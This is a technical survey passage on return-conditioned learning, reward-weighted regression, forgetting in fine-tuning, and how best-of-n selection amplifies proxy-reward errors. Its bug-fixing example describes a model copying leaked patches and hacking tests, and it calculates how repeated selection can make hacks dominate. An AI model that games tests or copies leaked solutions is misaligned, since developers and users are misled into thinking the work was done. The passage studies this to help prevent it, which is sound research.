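Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another example, in which requesting a higher return leads to a much worse result. One action always gives a reward of 0.9, and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Both returns occur in the data, but an operator who requests 1 gets a policy that always takes the risky action and averages a return of 0.1, while requesting 0.9 produces a policy that always takes the safe action.

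Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a similar gamble with losses. The base policy chooses equally among three actions. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of these gambles returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the attempts that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A policy conditioned on 1 therefore averages (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5), or −0.17. Conditioning on 1 excludes the attempts where the gamble lost, so in the remaining data it looks as reliable as the safe action.

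With unlimited data, a conditioned policy can provably reach a target reliably if and only if learning that the attempt will reach the target doesn't change the probabilities of the next state, once the past states and actions are known. A return of 1 fails this condition in the gambling example because knowing the return reveals that the gamble succeeded.

Their proposed method, ESPER, replaces the return label in three stages. First, a neural network learns to cluster attempts by the agent's behavior while leaving out any information that would help a second network predict the environment's random outcomes. ESPER then estimates the average return in each cluster. Finally, it trains the policy using these averages as labels instead of each attempt's own return. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action example, ideal clusters would separate the two actions, so ESPER would label them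 0.9 and 0.1. Requesting 0.9 would then always produce the good action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a decision transformer and CQL on three games of chance, including Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random. The highest possible expected score in each game is 1.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
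| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

"You Can't Count on Luck" argues that the usual benchmarks hide how decision transformers can fail when outcomes depend on chance, because simulated robots and Atari games are nearly deterministic. The original decision transformer's high scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in conversation or driving. ESPER, the method the paper proposes, loses some of the simplicity of supervised learning because two of its networks train against each other.

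### From training loss to lost return

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' other theorem is the actual reduction to supervised learning. It compares the ideal conditioned policy π_f with the trained policy π̂_f:

J(π_f) − J(π̂_f) ≤ (C/α) H² √(2L).

The supervised error L is the KL divergence of the network's action probabilities from the correct conditional probabilities, averaged over the states and returns in the data. C is the largest ratio between how often the ideal policy visits a state and how often the base policy does. The coverage requirement is now stricter, because the base policy must earn exactly the remaining target with probability at least α in every state.

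The proof has four steps, and each adds a factor.

1. If two policies choose differently, the states they reach drift apart over the attempt. The difference in return is at most H² times the average difference in their action probabilities, measured on the ideal policy's states.
2. The training data come from the base policy's states, where the error may be smaller. Moving the average to those states costs a factor of C.
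3. The network trains on every return in the data, but the operator uses it only at the target. An error confined to the target may contribute as little as a fraction α of the average error, so the bound includes 1/α.
4. Training controls the KL divergence, and an inequality due to Pinsker converts this into a difference in probabilities. The conversion introduces the square root.

Suppose an attempt has 100 steps, C is 5, and α is 1%. To guarantee a performance loss of at most 10 out of a possible 100, L would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹² nats, far below anything a developer could measure. L also can't be read directly from the ordinary training loss, which includes the unpredictability of the recorded actions. This fits Emmons and colleagues' earlier finding that networks with nearly identical held-out losses could earn quite different returns.

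The guarantee is more useful for a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt. H is 1 if the whole answer counts as one action, and C is 1 if the prompts come from the same distribution as in training. If the base model earns the target rating at least half the time on every prompt, a divergence of 0.00125 nats per answer then guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. But if the base model never earns the target rating on some prompt, α is zero and there is no guarantee.

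The theorem compares the trained policy with the ideal conditioned policy, not with the best possible policy. In the two-action example, a perfect fit makes L zero, and the theorem correctly implies that the trained policy does no worse than the ideal conditioned policy, which earns 0.5. Comparing the trained policy with the best one requires adding the errors from both theorems. With a finite dataset, one term of the combined bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so halving that term takes 16 times as many attempts.

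Similar results hold for cloning the top fraction of attempts, the method closest to filtered fine-tuning. The corresponding fitting bound is C·H²√(2L), without the factor 1/α. However, the method trains only on the attempts it keeps, so if one attempt in a thousand is good enough, a dataset of a million attempts provides only a thousand examples.

### When coverage shrinks exponentially

The factor 1/α can be very large even when the environment is deterministic. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first action leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, a correct action earns 1, but the base policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, a correct action earns 0.5, and the base policy takes it half the time. Any further reward requires an unbroken run of correct actions.

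Earning a total of k on the better branch takes k correct actions, which happens with probability about 0.1ᵏ. On the worse branch it takes 2k correct actions, which happens with probability about 0.5²ᵏ, or 0.25ᵏ. Every positive total that both branches can reach is therefore more common on the worse branch, so requesting it steers the policy there. Only totals above H/2 are impossible on the worse branch, and the base policy earns such a total with probability at most about 10^(−H/2). Learning the right first action therefore takes on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts, or ten billion for a horizon of 20.

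*Dynamic programming*, the basis of most value-function methods, avoids this problem. It calculates each state's value from the reward and the value of the next state, so it needs examples of each useful step but not of a whole successful attempt. In this example, one in ten visits to the better branch shows the correct action.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments with a point moving toward a goal. They labeled the same random walks with three different reward functions. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, almost no recorded attempt had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. When the reward rose gradually as the point approached the goal, the policies did well, though still worse than the best value-based method. On a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations with a robotic hand, the decision transformer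 beat the value-based methods, but the value-based methods recovered on a related dataset with 5,000 expert attempts. Return conditioning thus seems most useful when the data are good but scarce.

### Combining partial successes

Return conditioning can also fail at stitching, even with unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example can be adapted to bug fixing. Some recorded attempts start from the bug report, open the faulty file half the time, and always fail. Others start with the faulty file open and always fix the bug. A good policy starting from the bug report would open the file and then fix the bug.

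No recorded attempt that started from the bug report succeeded, so conditioning on success is undefined there. A policy conditioned on failure opens the right file half the time, then repeats a failed repair. An operator could change the target to success once the file is open, which would fix the bug half the time, but changing the target violates the consistency condition. Even with the new target, a decision transformer that sees the whole history could fail, because that history matches only failed attempts.

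Neural networks might generalize well enough to avoid this, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested two versions of a navigation task. In the easier version, the most common recorded behavior led to a place from which other recorded attempts reached the goal. A small network that saw only the current state did almost as well as the value-based methods, but the decision transformer failed completely. In the harder version, most recorded attempts from the start went the wrong way, and the small network failed too.

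*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) turns the counterexample into a general theorem. For any return-conditioned algorithm that uses only the current state, there is a deterministic environment, and a dataset containing every action in every state, where the policy falls short of the best return by at least 1/2. The proof constructs two environments that have different rewards but produce the same labeled training data, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them and must fail in at least one. Another theorem shows that decision transformers with a history of any length have a positive probability of failing to stitch trajectories together.

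Value-based methods repeatedly update their estimates, and their guarantees usually require *Bellman completeness*, which means the network must be able to represent the result of every update. A larger network does not necessarily meet this condition. Zhou and colleagues construct tasks where a return-conditioned network needs only a fixed number of hidden units, while a two-layer value network needs a number that grows in proportion to the number of states. The return-conditioned network's advantage depends on the data including an optimal attempt.

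Zhou and colleagues get stitching without value functions by training one model to predict the environment and another to reproduce the base policy's actions. They simulate new attempts with the two models and add promising ones to the training data. The method outperformed both kinds of competitor on several simulated robot tasks. Every part uses supervised learning, but selecting simulated attempts for high predicted return can also select attempts that score well only because of errors in the simulation.

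### Raising the target along the way

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop the consistency condition. Their method sets the target in each state to the highest remaining return that any recorded attempt earned from that state. They prove that the resulting ideal policy does at least as well as any conditioned policy with a consistent target. In the bug-fixing example, the target is failure at the start, because no attempt from there succeeded, and success once the right file is open. The policy therefore fixes the bug half the time instead of never.

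To fix the bug every time, a policy must take into account from the start that opening the file makes success possible. A version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support. Liu and colleagues say this closes a theoretical gap between return conditioning and dynamic programming.

The comparison with consistent targets no longer holds when outcomes depend on luck. In the choice between a certain 0.9 and a 10% chance of 1, the highest recorded return is 1, so the method always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. A consistent target of 0.9 would earn 0.9. Liu and colleagues also give a bound for random environments, but it compares the trained policy with the same ideal policy, which gambles here, so it does not rule out the gamble.

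In practice, the gains depended on the task. Across nine robot datasets, the new method raised the small network's average score to 66.9, from 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets. The decision transformer improved only from 74.7 to about 76.5. In a medium-sized maze that requires stitching, the small network's score rose from 0.1 to at most 0.4 out of 100. A version with a learned value function averaged about 85 on the robot datasets, below QT's 89.8.

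### Harm that the reward omits

Ross and Bagnell's bound on behavior cloning compares the clone with a human expert under any cost, recorded or not. The guarantees that a conditioned policy reaches its target, or comes close to the best policy, cover only the reward the developer supplied. The fitting theorem can be extended to unrecorded harm, because its proof uses only the range of the reward. A well-fitted network therefore causes about as much unrecorded harm as the ideal conditioned policy, but none of these theorems limits how much harm that policy causes.

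Suppose that in the two-action example, the action rewarded 90% of the time is copying a leaked patch, and the one rewarded 10% of the time is an honest repair. The base policy copies in 10% of attempts, and conditioning on success raises this to 50%. Ideal ESPER labels would correct the statistical flaw in return conditioning, but they would also make the model cheat by copying the patch in every attempt.

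## What happens when the policy trains on its own output

A developer who calls the outer loop stable may mean that each fit is stable or that the whole sequence of fits is stable. The first claim is well supported, but it does not imply the second.

### Why stable fits can add up to an unstable loop

Within one fit, the data stay the same, so later updates can correct a bad update. When the policy trains on its own output over several rounds, a mistake that remains at the end of a round also changes the next round's data, and the next fit then reproduces the mistake accurately.

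Suppose the bug-fixing model knows two repairs that always pass, and uses each half the time. In every round, a developer samples four attempts, keeps them all because they all pass, and trains the model to match the sample's frequencies exactly. Both repairs earn the same reward, but there is a one in eight chance that all four attempts in the first round use the same repair, and the other then disappears for good. The chance that two attempts use different repairs starts at 50% and shrinks by a quarter per round on average, to about 12% after five rounds. With 100 attempts per round, it shrinks by only 1% per round. A network trained in small steps also drifts because of random sampling, but more slowly.

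A developer watching the training loss would see it improve as the model lost a working repair. The lowest possible loss is 0.69 nats per attempt when the data are split evenly between the two repairs, 0.33 when the split is 90/10, and zero when only one repair remains.

### Exact reward-weighted regression reaches the optimum

With unlimited data, this kind of chance plays no part. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that the loop then approaches an optimal policy. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its average return Q(s, a) and divides by the state's average return V(s). If the new policy chooses the next action and the old one handles the rest, the expected return from state s rises by

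Var(Q) / V(s),

where the variance is over the actions the old policy takes. With two repairs that score 0.9 and 0.3 and equal shares, the variance is 0.09 and the average is 0.6, so the gain is 0.15. A variance is never negative, so no round lowers the expected return from any state.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- Every reward is positive. Adding a constant to the reward can ensure this, but the developer has to know how low the reward can go.
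- The starting policy gives every action some probability.
- The states and actions form compact sets, roughly meaning bounded and including their edges, and rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously over them.
- The policy can represent any distribution, and the average returns are exact, so there is no neural network and no finite batch.

The remaining shortfall shrinks at least geometrically when there are finitely many states and actions, but it can shrink more slowly when actions are continuous. The speed depends on how close the alternatives' scores are. If two repairs start with equal shares, one that scores 0.9 passes a 99% share after 5 rounds against one that scores 0.3, but needs 44 rounds against one that scores 0.81.

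The 2021 paper also shows smooth convergence in a small maze, averaged over 100 random starting policies. The experiment used Bellman updates, which work backward from the values of later states, to calculate the average returns, so it confirms the formula more than the sampled algorithm that developers run.

A finite sample can break the guarantee in a single round. Once a policy always takes the same action, the variance is zero and the update changes nothing, even if the action is a poor one. Exact updates from a suitable starting policy never get stuck this way. But if the policy uses its best repair 1% of the time, a batch of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of missing it, and fitting the policy exactly to that batch removes the repair permanently.

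Transforming the reward can also change which policy is optimal. Štrupl and colleagues showed that this happens even with certain increasing transformations that earlier work had claimed were harmless. In the earlier choice between a certain return of 0.9 and a 10% chance of 1, weighting by exp(return/temperature) with a temperature of 0.03 gives the gamble about 2.8 times the average weight of the safe action. Repeated rounds then converge on the gamble, which earns 0.1 on average.

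Convergence is also not evidence of safety, because the policy converges to the optimum of whatever score the developer supplied. If the pass rates in the Qwen Team's data stayed fixed, exact reward weighting would improve the overall score in every round and end with a policy that always retrieves an existing solution.

### Loops that relabel their failures

Return conditioning can run in a loop too. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning* is a close relative in which the command is a state to reach instead of a return. An *online decision transformer* is a decision transformer that keeps training on its own attempts, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, analyze both, together with upside-down reinforcement learning, as versions of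 one procedure:

1. Draw a command, consisting of a goal and a number of steps, and run the current policy under it.
2. Cut the attempts into segments and label each with its length and the goal it actually reached.
3. Fit a new policy to predict a segment's first action from its starting state and its label.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

The original decision transformer corresponds to a single pass. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem suggests that one pass is enough in a deterministic environment if the starting policy tries every action some of the time. The new policy then carries out every command that the starting policy's attempts showed to be achievable, but the operator still has to choose a good command.

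In a random environment, relabeled failures limit how much the policy improves. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action example, the actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the starting policy picks the better one 10% of the time. If the operator asks for a return of 1 in half the attempts and 0 in the other half, some attempts that received the command 0 earn 1 by chance, and the next fit uses them as examples of how to earn 1. Under the command 1, the better action's share is 50% after one round, 76% after two and 86% after three, but it never passes 90%. The success rate therefore levels off at 82%, although always taking the better action would give 90%.

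Repetition still helps a great deal, and the shortfall shrinks as the noise decreases. If the two actions succeed 99% and 1% of the time, the loop settles at a 98% success rate, one percentage point below the best possible.

The 2025 analysis proves a general version of this result. In environments close enough to deterministic, the policy's success at carrying out commands is close to optimal after any finite number of rounds. For the limit of infinitely many rounds, the proof also requires either that the initial commands cover every relevant combination of state and command or that the optimal policy is unique. The problem is still open without either condition. Mixing a little uniformly random behavior into the policy after every round removes the need for these conditions. This mixing resembles the online decision transformer's bonus.

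The loop can be fragile when the environment is farther from deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues construct random environments in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities causes a large jump in the success rate. Conditioning is prone to such jumps because it depends on ratios of probabilities. Suppose a goal occurs only by accident, once in a million attempts after one action and twice in a million after another. When a policy that used both actions equally is conditioned on that goal, it will choose the second action twice as often as the first. Swapping the two rates reverses this preference, and shrinking both by the same factor does not weaken it.

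The jump in success does not occur in near-deterministic environments, but the policy can still jump between equally good actions from the second round on. All these results assume finitely many states, unlimited samples and no neural network.

The procedure becomes reliable in random environments if the loop keeps only segments that run to the end of the attempt and reach the goal they were given. With this restriction, it becomes reward-weighted regression and inherits that method's convergence. In the two-action example, the better action's share under the command 1 would be 50%, 90% and 98.8% after the first three rounds and would approach 100%. Learning is slower, however, because the loop discards most of its data. Learning from relabeled failures was a main attraction of return conditioning, but it also removes the guarantee of convergence.

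Keeping the highest-return attempts, as Srivastava and colleagues did, can have a similar effect. If the return is 0 or 1 and all segments run to the end, the stored data gradually fill with successes and the method becomes reward-weighted regression. But if high returns are rare even with good play, and pursuing them risks dead ends, favoring those attempts can lower the average return.

### Stability on language models

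Language models violate the assumptions about exact averages and unlimited data, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Reinforcement learning seems to be unstable under particular conditions. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) started PPO from many stages of a supervised training run on a card game. PPO restored lost skills only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training version of the game. They attribute these limits to lopsided rewards, because the advantage estimates become noisy and the updates unstable when almost all answers pass or almost all fail.

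Under the same conditions, filtered fine-tuning should stall rather than diverge, apart from the random drift described above. If almost every sample fails the filter, there is little data to train on. If every sample passes and all of them come from the current model, the model imitates itself and the expected update is zero.

Training on old failures is another source of instability, even without a reinforcement learning loop. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) wanted to lower the probability of incorrect answers in a fixed dataset, but the simplest loss for this was too unstable to use, so they replaced it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes a similar collapse.

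A more stable method does not necessarily score higher. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, plain filtered fine-tuning and PPO reached almost the same final score on the larger model. But final scores are only indirect evidence of stability, because they don't show how many runs a developer had to abandon or retune.

### Loss of variety

Over repeated rounds, exact reward weighting eliminates every answer that scores below the best and keeps those tied for best in their original proportions. Finite samples add random drift, which can eliminate good answers too. Both effects limit what later rounds can learn, because the policy learns only from answers it still produces.

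Researchers often measure variety by how many problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. A problem the model solves 2% of the time has a 73% chance of counting as solved, and one it solves 0.2% of the time has a 12% chance. In one setting in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO raised its success rate on a single attempt from 32.2% to 63.0%, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 84.8% to 70.3%. On Chaudhry's counting task, that share fell by only about two points.

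Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied. Training only on successes may do this sooner, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but that comparison covers only one pair of algorithms on mathematics.

### Forgetting under the two kinds of training

Three studies from 2025 found that supervised fine-tuning readily causes *catastrophic forgetting*, which is damage to a model's other skills, and that reinforcement learning causes less of it or partly reverses it. If supervised training disturbed a model less than reinforcement learning does, it should also have caused less forgetting.

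The findings on drift that Lambert reports come from Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can. For each method, they tried dozens of settings and compared the runs that had the best trade-offs between new and old skills. GRPO used a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. As it improved the language model on the new task, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial drops.

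Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each run used one of three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They then tested the model on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety test sets. The supervised data were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each table cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

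| Model and method | Instructions | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
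| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On a test of ordinary conversation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model originally won 41.6% of comparisons against GPT-4. It won none after supervised training on Countdown, and 42.0% after GRPO instead. The drop to zero probably means the model had stopped responding normally, not that it had lost all the relevant knowledge. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a little retraining can revive abilities that seemed forgotten.

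Jin and colleagues tested models throughout training instead of only at the end. In their card game, the model combines four cards to make 24. Face cards count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed version of the test. Accuracy on the changed version peaked early in supervised training and then fell, while the loss on the original version kept improving. They found the same pattern in a broader training sequence, with supervised training on reasoning traces and then reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows scores outside the training tasks.

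| Stage | Qwen 7B, average | Qwen 7B, safety | Qwen 3B, average | Qwen 3B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best supervised checkpoint | 55.3 | 74.5 | 46.4 | 65.9 |
| End of supervised training | 51.1 | 70.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 72.9 | 43.6 | 62.5 |

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restores what later supervised training destroyed. The comparison somewhat favors the early checkpoint, because they chose it for high scores on the same kinds of tests. A developer watching only the training loss would have no reason to stop training at that checkpoint.

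### Fresh samples matter more than the loss function

As Lambert reports, drift depends on whether a model trains on its own answers or on answers from another source. To test whether forgetting also depends on this, Shenfeld and colleagues drew answers from the current model throughout training and fine-tuned only on the correct ones. This is filtered fine-tuning with an outer loop that runs at every step. On the chemistry task, this method preserved old skills about as well as GRPO.

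Training only on samples from the starting model did not prevent forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues filtered each model's own initial answers and trained on them for two passes. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions, this lowered scores on the other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 for training on the larger model's answers and 0.3 for GRPO. When the researchers instead drew new samples at the start of every pass, two Qwen models forgot little or nothing, and they matched or beat the accuracy of training on outside answers. Resampling, the outer loop that undermines the guarantees of a single fit, therefore protected the models' existing skills.

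KL regularization and the way GRPO computes advantages explain much less. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, which doesn't use GRPO's normalized advantages, learned less but still forgot little. Chen, Razin and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) that the form of the advantage estimate accounts for the reduced forgetting.

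### Distance from the starting policy

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Many policies can solve a task, and some are much closer to the original than others. Suppose the bug-fixing model produces one passing repair in 45% of attempts, another in 15%, and a failing patch in about 40%. Three new policies would each pass every test. The first keeps the two passing repairs in their existing 75/25 ratio, which moves the model by 0.51 nats, measured as KL(new ‖ old). The second always uses the less common of the two repairs, which moves it by 1.9 nats. The third always copies an outside expert's repair that the original model writes once in 1,000 attempts, which moves it by 6.9 nats.

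Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for any filter with rewards of 0 and 1, no policy that always passes is closer than the first of these. They also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient training ends at the closest optimal policy the model can represent, even without a penalty on divergence.

To test the explanation, researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the right parity. They measured forgetting as lost accuracy on images of clothing. Because many labelings were correct, they could calculate the one closest to the network's original behavior. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained network matched reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that the target distribution matters more than the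 training algorithm.

The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites for divergence comes from this small experiment, where measures of how much the network's weights changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for divergence was 0.71. The best predictor was KL(old ‖ new), but the theorem concerns KL(new ‖ old), so the proof doesn't fully explain the measurements.

Later evidence for the law is weaker. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. The Llama run that lost 34.6 points had a smaller divergence than the one that lost 28.9. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*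 (2026) reports that in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

A policy's change on the new task is only an indirect measure of its changes elsewhere. Khan and colleagues prove a bound that uses the divergence on the old tasks. If scores range from 0 to 1, the average score on those tasks changes by at most the average of √(2 KL). A divergence of 0.02 nats on every old prompt thus allows a change of up to 20 percentage points. To use this bound to safeguard refusals, a developer would have to measure divergence on the harmful requests that the model should refuse.

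The distance explanation predicts that a model trained on its own samples will forget little when it already solves most problems and the samples stay fresh. It predicts more forgetting when the filter keeps rare successes, or when a search supplies answers the model would almost never write, because fitting them moves the policy much further.

The models forgot heavily after training on one filtered batch, even though the ideal fit to that batch is close to the starting model. They did not reach that fit. The Llama model's estimated divergence on general-knowledge questions was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO. Repeated passes over at most five answers per question probably made those exact answers far more likely than the filter required. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task.

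Supervised training can also keep old behavior if the data include it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models a policy as a mixture of old and new behavior. In this model, supervised training on new examples alone drives the old share to zero, but if a fraction λ of the examples are old, the share settles at λ. Reinforcement learning keeps old behavior even without old examples, but its target distribution already contains that behavior. The result depends on the targets as well as the objectives, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* notes about a similar comparison.

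*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that has the latest model answer a small set of old prompts, filters the answers by reward, and adds those that pass to the new training data as ordinary examples. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to using the model's own answers. But replaying low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay, so the filter seems to matter too.

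Keeping a model close to its starting point preserves its faults along with its skills. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* warns that these faults can include biases and unsafe capabilities. If the bug-fixing model already searches for leaked patches in some attempts, a method that changes it as little as possible does nothing to discourage this.

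## How much optimization pressure each method applies

Selecting by reward can turn a policy's occasional cheating into its main behavior. How fast this happens depends on the selection rule, the number of rounds and how highly the proxy reward scores the cheating.

Suppose the bug-fixing model now gets a graded score, and an honest repair loses a tenth of a point for running slowly. On one particular bug, the base policy's attempts have three outcomes:

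| Outcome | Share of attempts | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed patch | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| Honest repair | 20% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Hacked tests | 1% | 1.0 | 0 |

The average true reward is the share of honest repairs. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations below assume unlimited samples and a perfect fit.

### The target shared with KL-penalized reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

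E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average is over the policy's own answers y, π₀ is the base policy and β is the price of each nat of divergence. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute it into the objective. The result is

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

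The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Exponential reward weighting has the same target as penalized reinforcement learning. It samples attempts from π₀ and weights each one by exp(r/β), so a policy that fits the weighted data perfectly reproduces the weighted frequencies. With β = 0.1, one round of weighted imitation and a fully converged run of penalized reinforcement learning both produce a policy that repairs the bug honestly 88% of the time and hacks the tests 12% of the time. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats a range of alignment methods, including fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, as attempts to solve this same penalized problem.

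The two methods part ways after the first round. Reinforcement learning usually keeps measuring divergence from the original π₀, so once it has reached π*, further training changes nothing. The weighted loop draws its next batch from the new policy and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β),

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore end where reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.01 would end. In the example, the share of hacks rises from 12% to 27% after two rounds, 50% after three and 99.9% after ten. A developer who replaces penalized reinforcement learning with repeated weighted imitation at the same β gets more optimization pressure from the second round on. Reinforcement learning without any penalty has no such stopping point either, and would eventually hack every time.

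Weighting by the reward itself applies less optimization pressure here. Since r = exp(ln r), it is the same as exponential weighting with ln r as the reward and β = 1, and the logarithms of the rewards for a hack (1.0) and an honest repair (0.9) differ by only 0.105. The first round removes all the failures and leaves 5.3% hacks. The odds of a hack against an honest repair start at 1 to 20, and each round, including the first, multiplies them by 1/0.9. Hacks therefore outnumber honest repairs by round 29 and exceed 90% of the samples by round 50.

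### Repeated best-of-n

Best-of-n returns a particular answer if none of the n samples scores higher and at least one of them is that answer. For answers with distinct scores, Beirami and colleagues write its probability as

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the chance that a base sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Ten attempts all avoid hacking with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. Best-of-10 therefore returns a hack 9.6% of the time, a failure 9.5% of the time and an honest repair 81% of the time.

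If the model learns to imitate this selection perfectly, a second round picks the best of ten answers that are each the best of ten. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule that k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵏ.

| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent n | Honest | Hacked | Proxy reward | KL from base, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 0.19 | 0 |
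| 1 | 10 | 81.0% | 9.6% | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% | 0.96 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.004% | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 4.60 |

The true reward is highest at n = 14, where 83% of the answers are honest. Beyond that point the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. A developer who sees only the proxy would consider the second round a success.

Picking the best of several answers at deployment counts as another round of selection. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training methods designed for models that will still use best-of-n at deployment. If a developer trains the example model to imitate best-of-10 and then serves the best of ten of its answers, users get a hack 63% of the time.

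The usual formula for how far best-of-n moves a policy is

KL(best-of-n ‖ base) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy can be calculated from u, an answer's reward rank among the base policy's answers, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If there are no ties, u is uniform under the base policy and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ under best-of-n. The divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u under the best-of-n density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

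*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if every answer has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. Otherwise it is an upper bound, sometimes a loose one. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that is equally likely to produce a good or a bad answer. Its divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the three-outcome example, the formula gives 1.40, 3.62 and 5.91 nats for the three rounds, while the true values are 1.15, 2.85 and 4.60. Pass/fail scores often tie, so a developer who trains on test results can't treat the formula as exact.

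Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n is the optimum of a KL-penalized problem. Without ties, that problem's reward is the logarithm of the answer's rank u, and the weight on its KL penalty is 1/(n − 1). They conjecture that best-of-n is more robust to reward hacking because it ignores the size of the rewards and mainly avoids bad answers.

Which method amplifies hacks faster depends on how the proxy goes wrong. If a bug in the scorer gave hacks a reward of 100 instead of 1, reward weighting would produce 85% hacks in one round, while best-of-10 would still produce 9.6%. If hacks scored 0.901, just above the score of an honest repair, hacks would overtake honest repairs after 2,698 rounds of reward weighting but after only two rounds of best-of-10, which picks the highest score regardless of the margin.

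### Filters and requested returns

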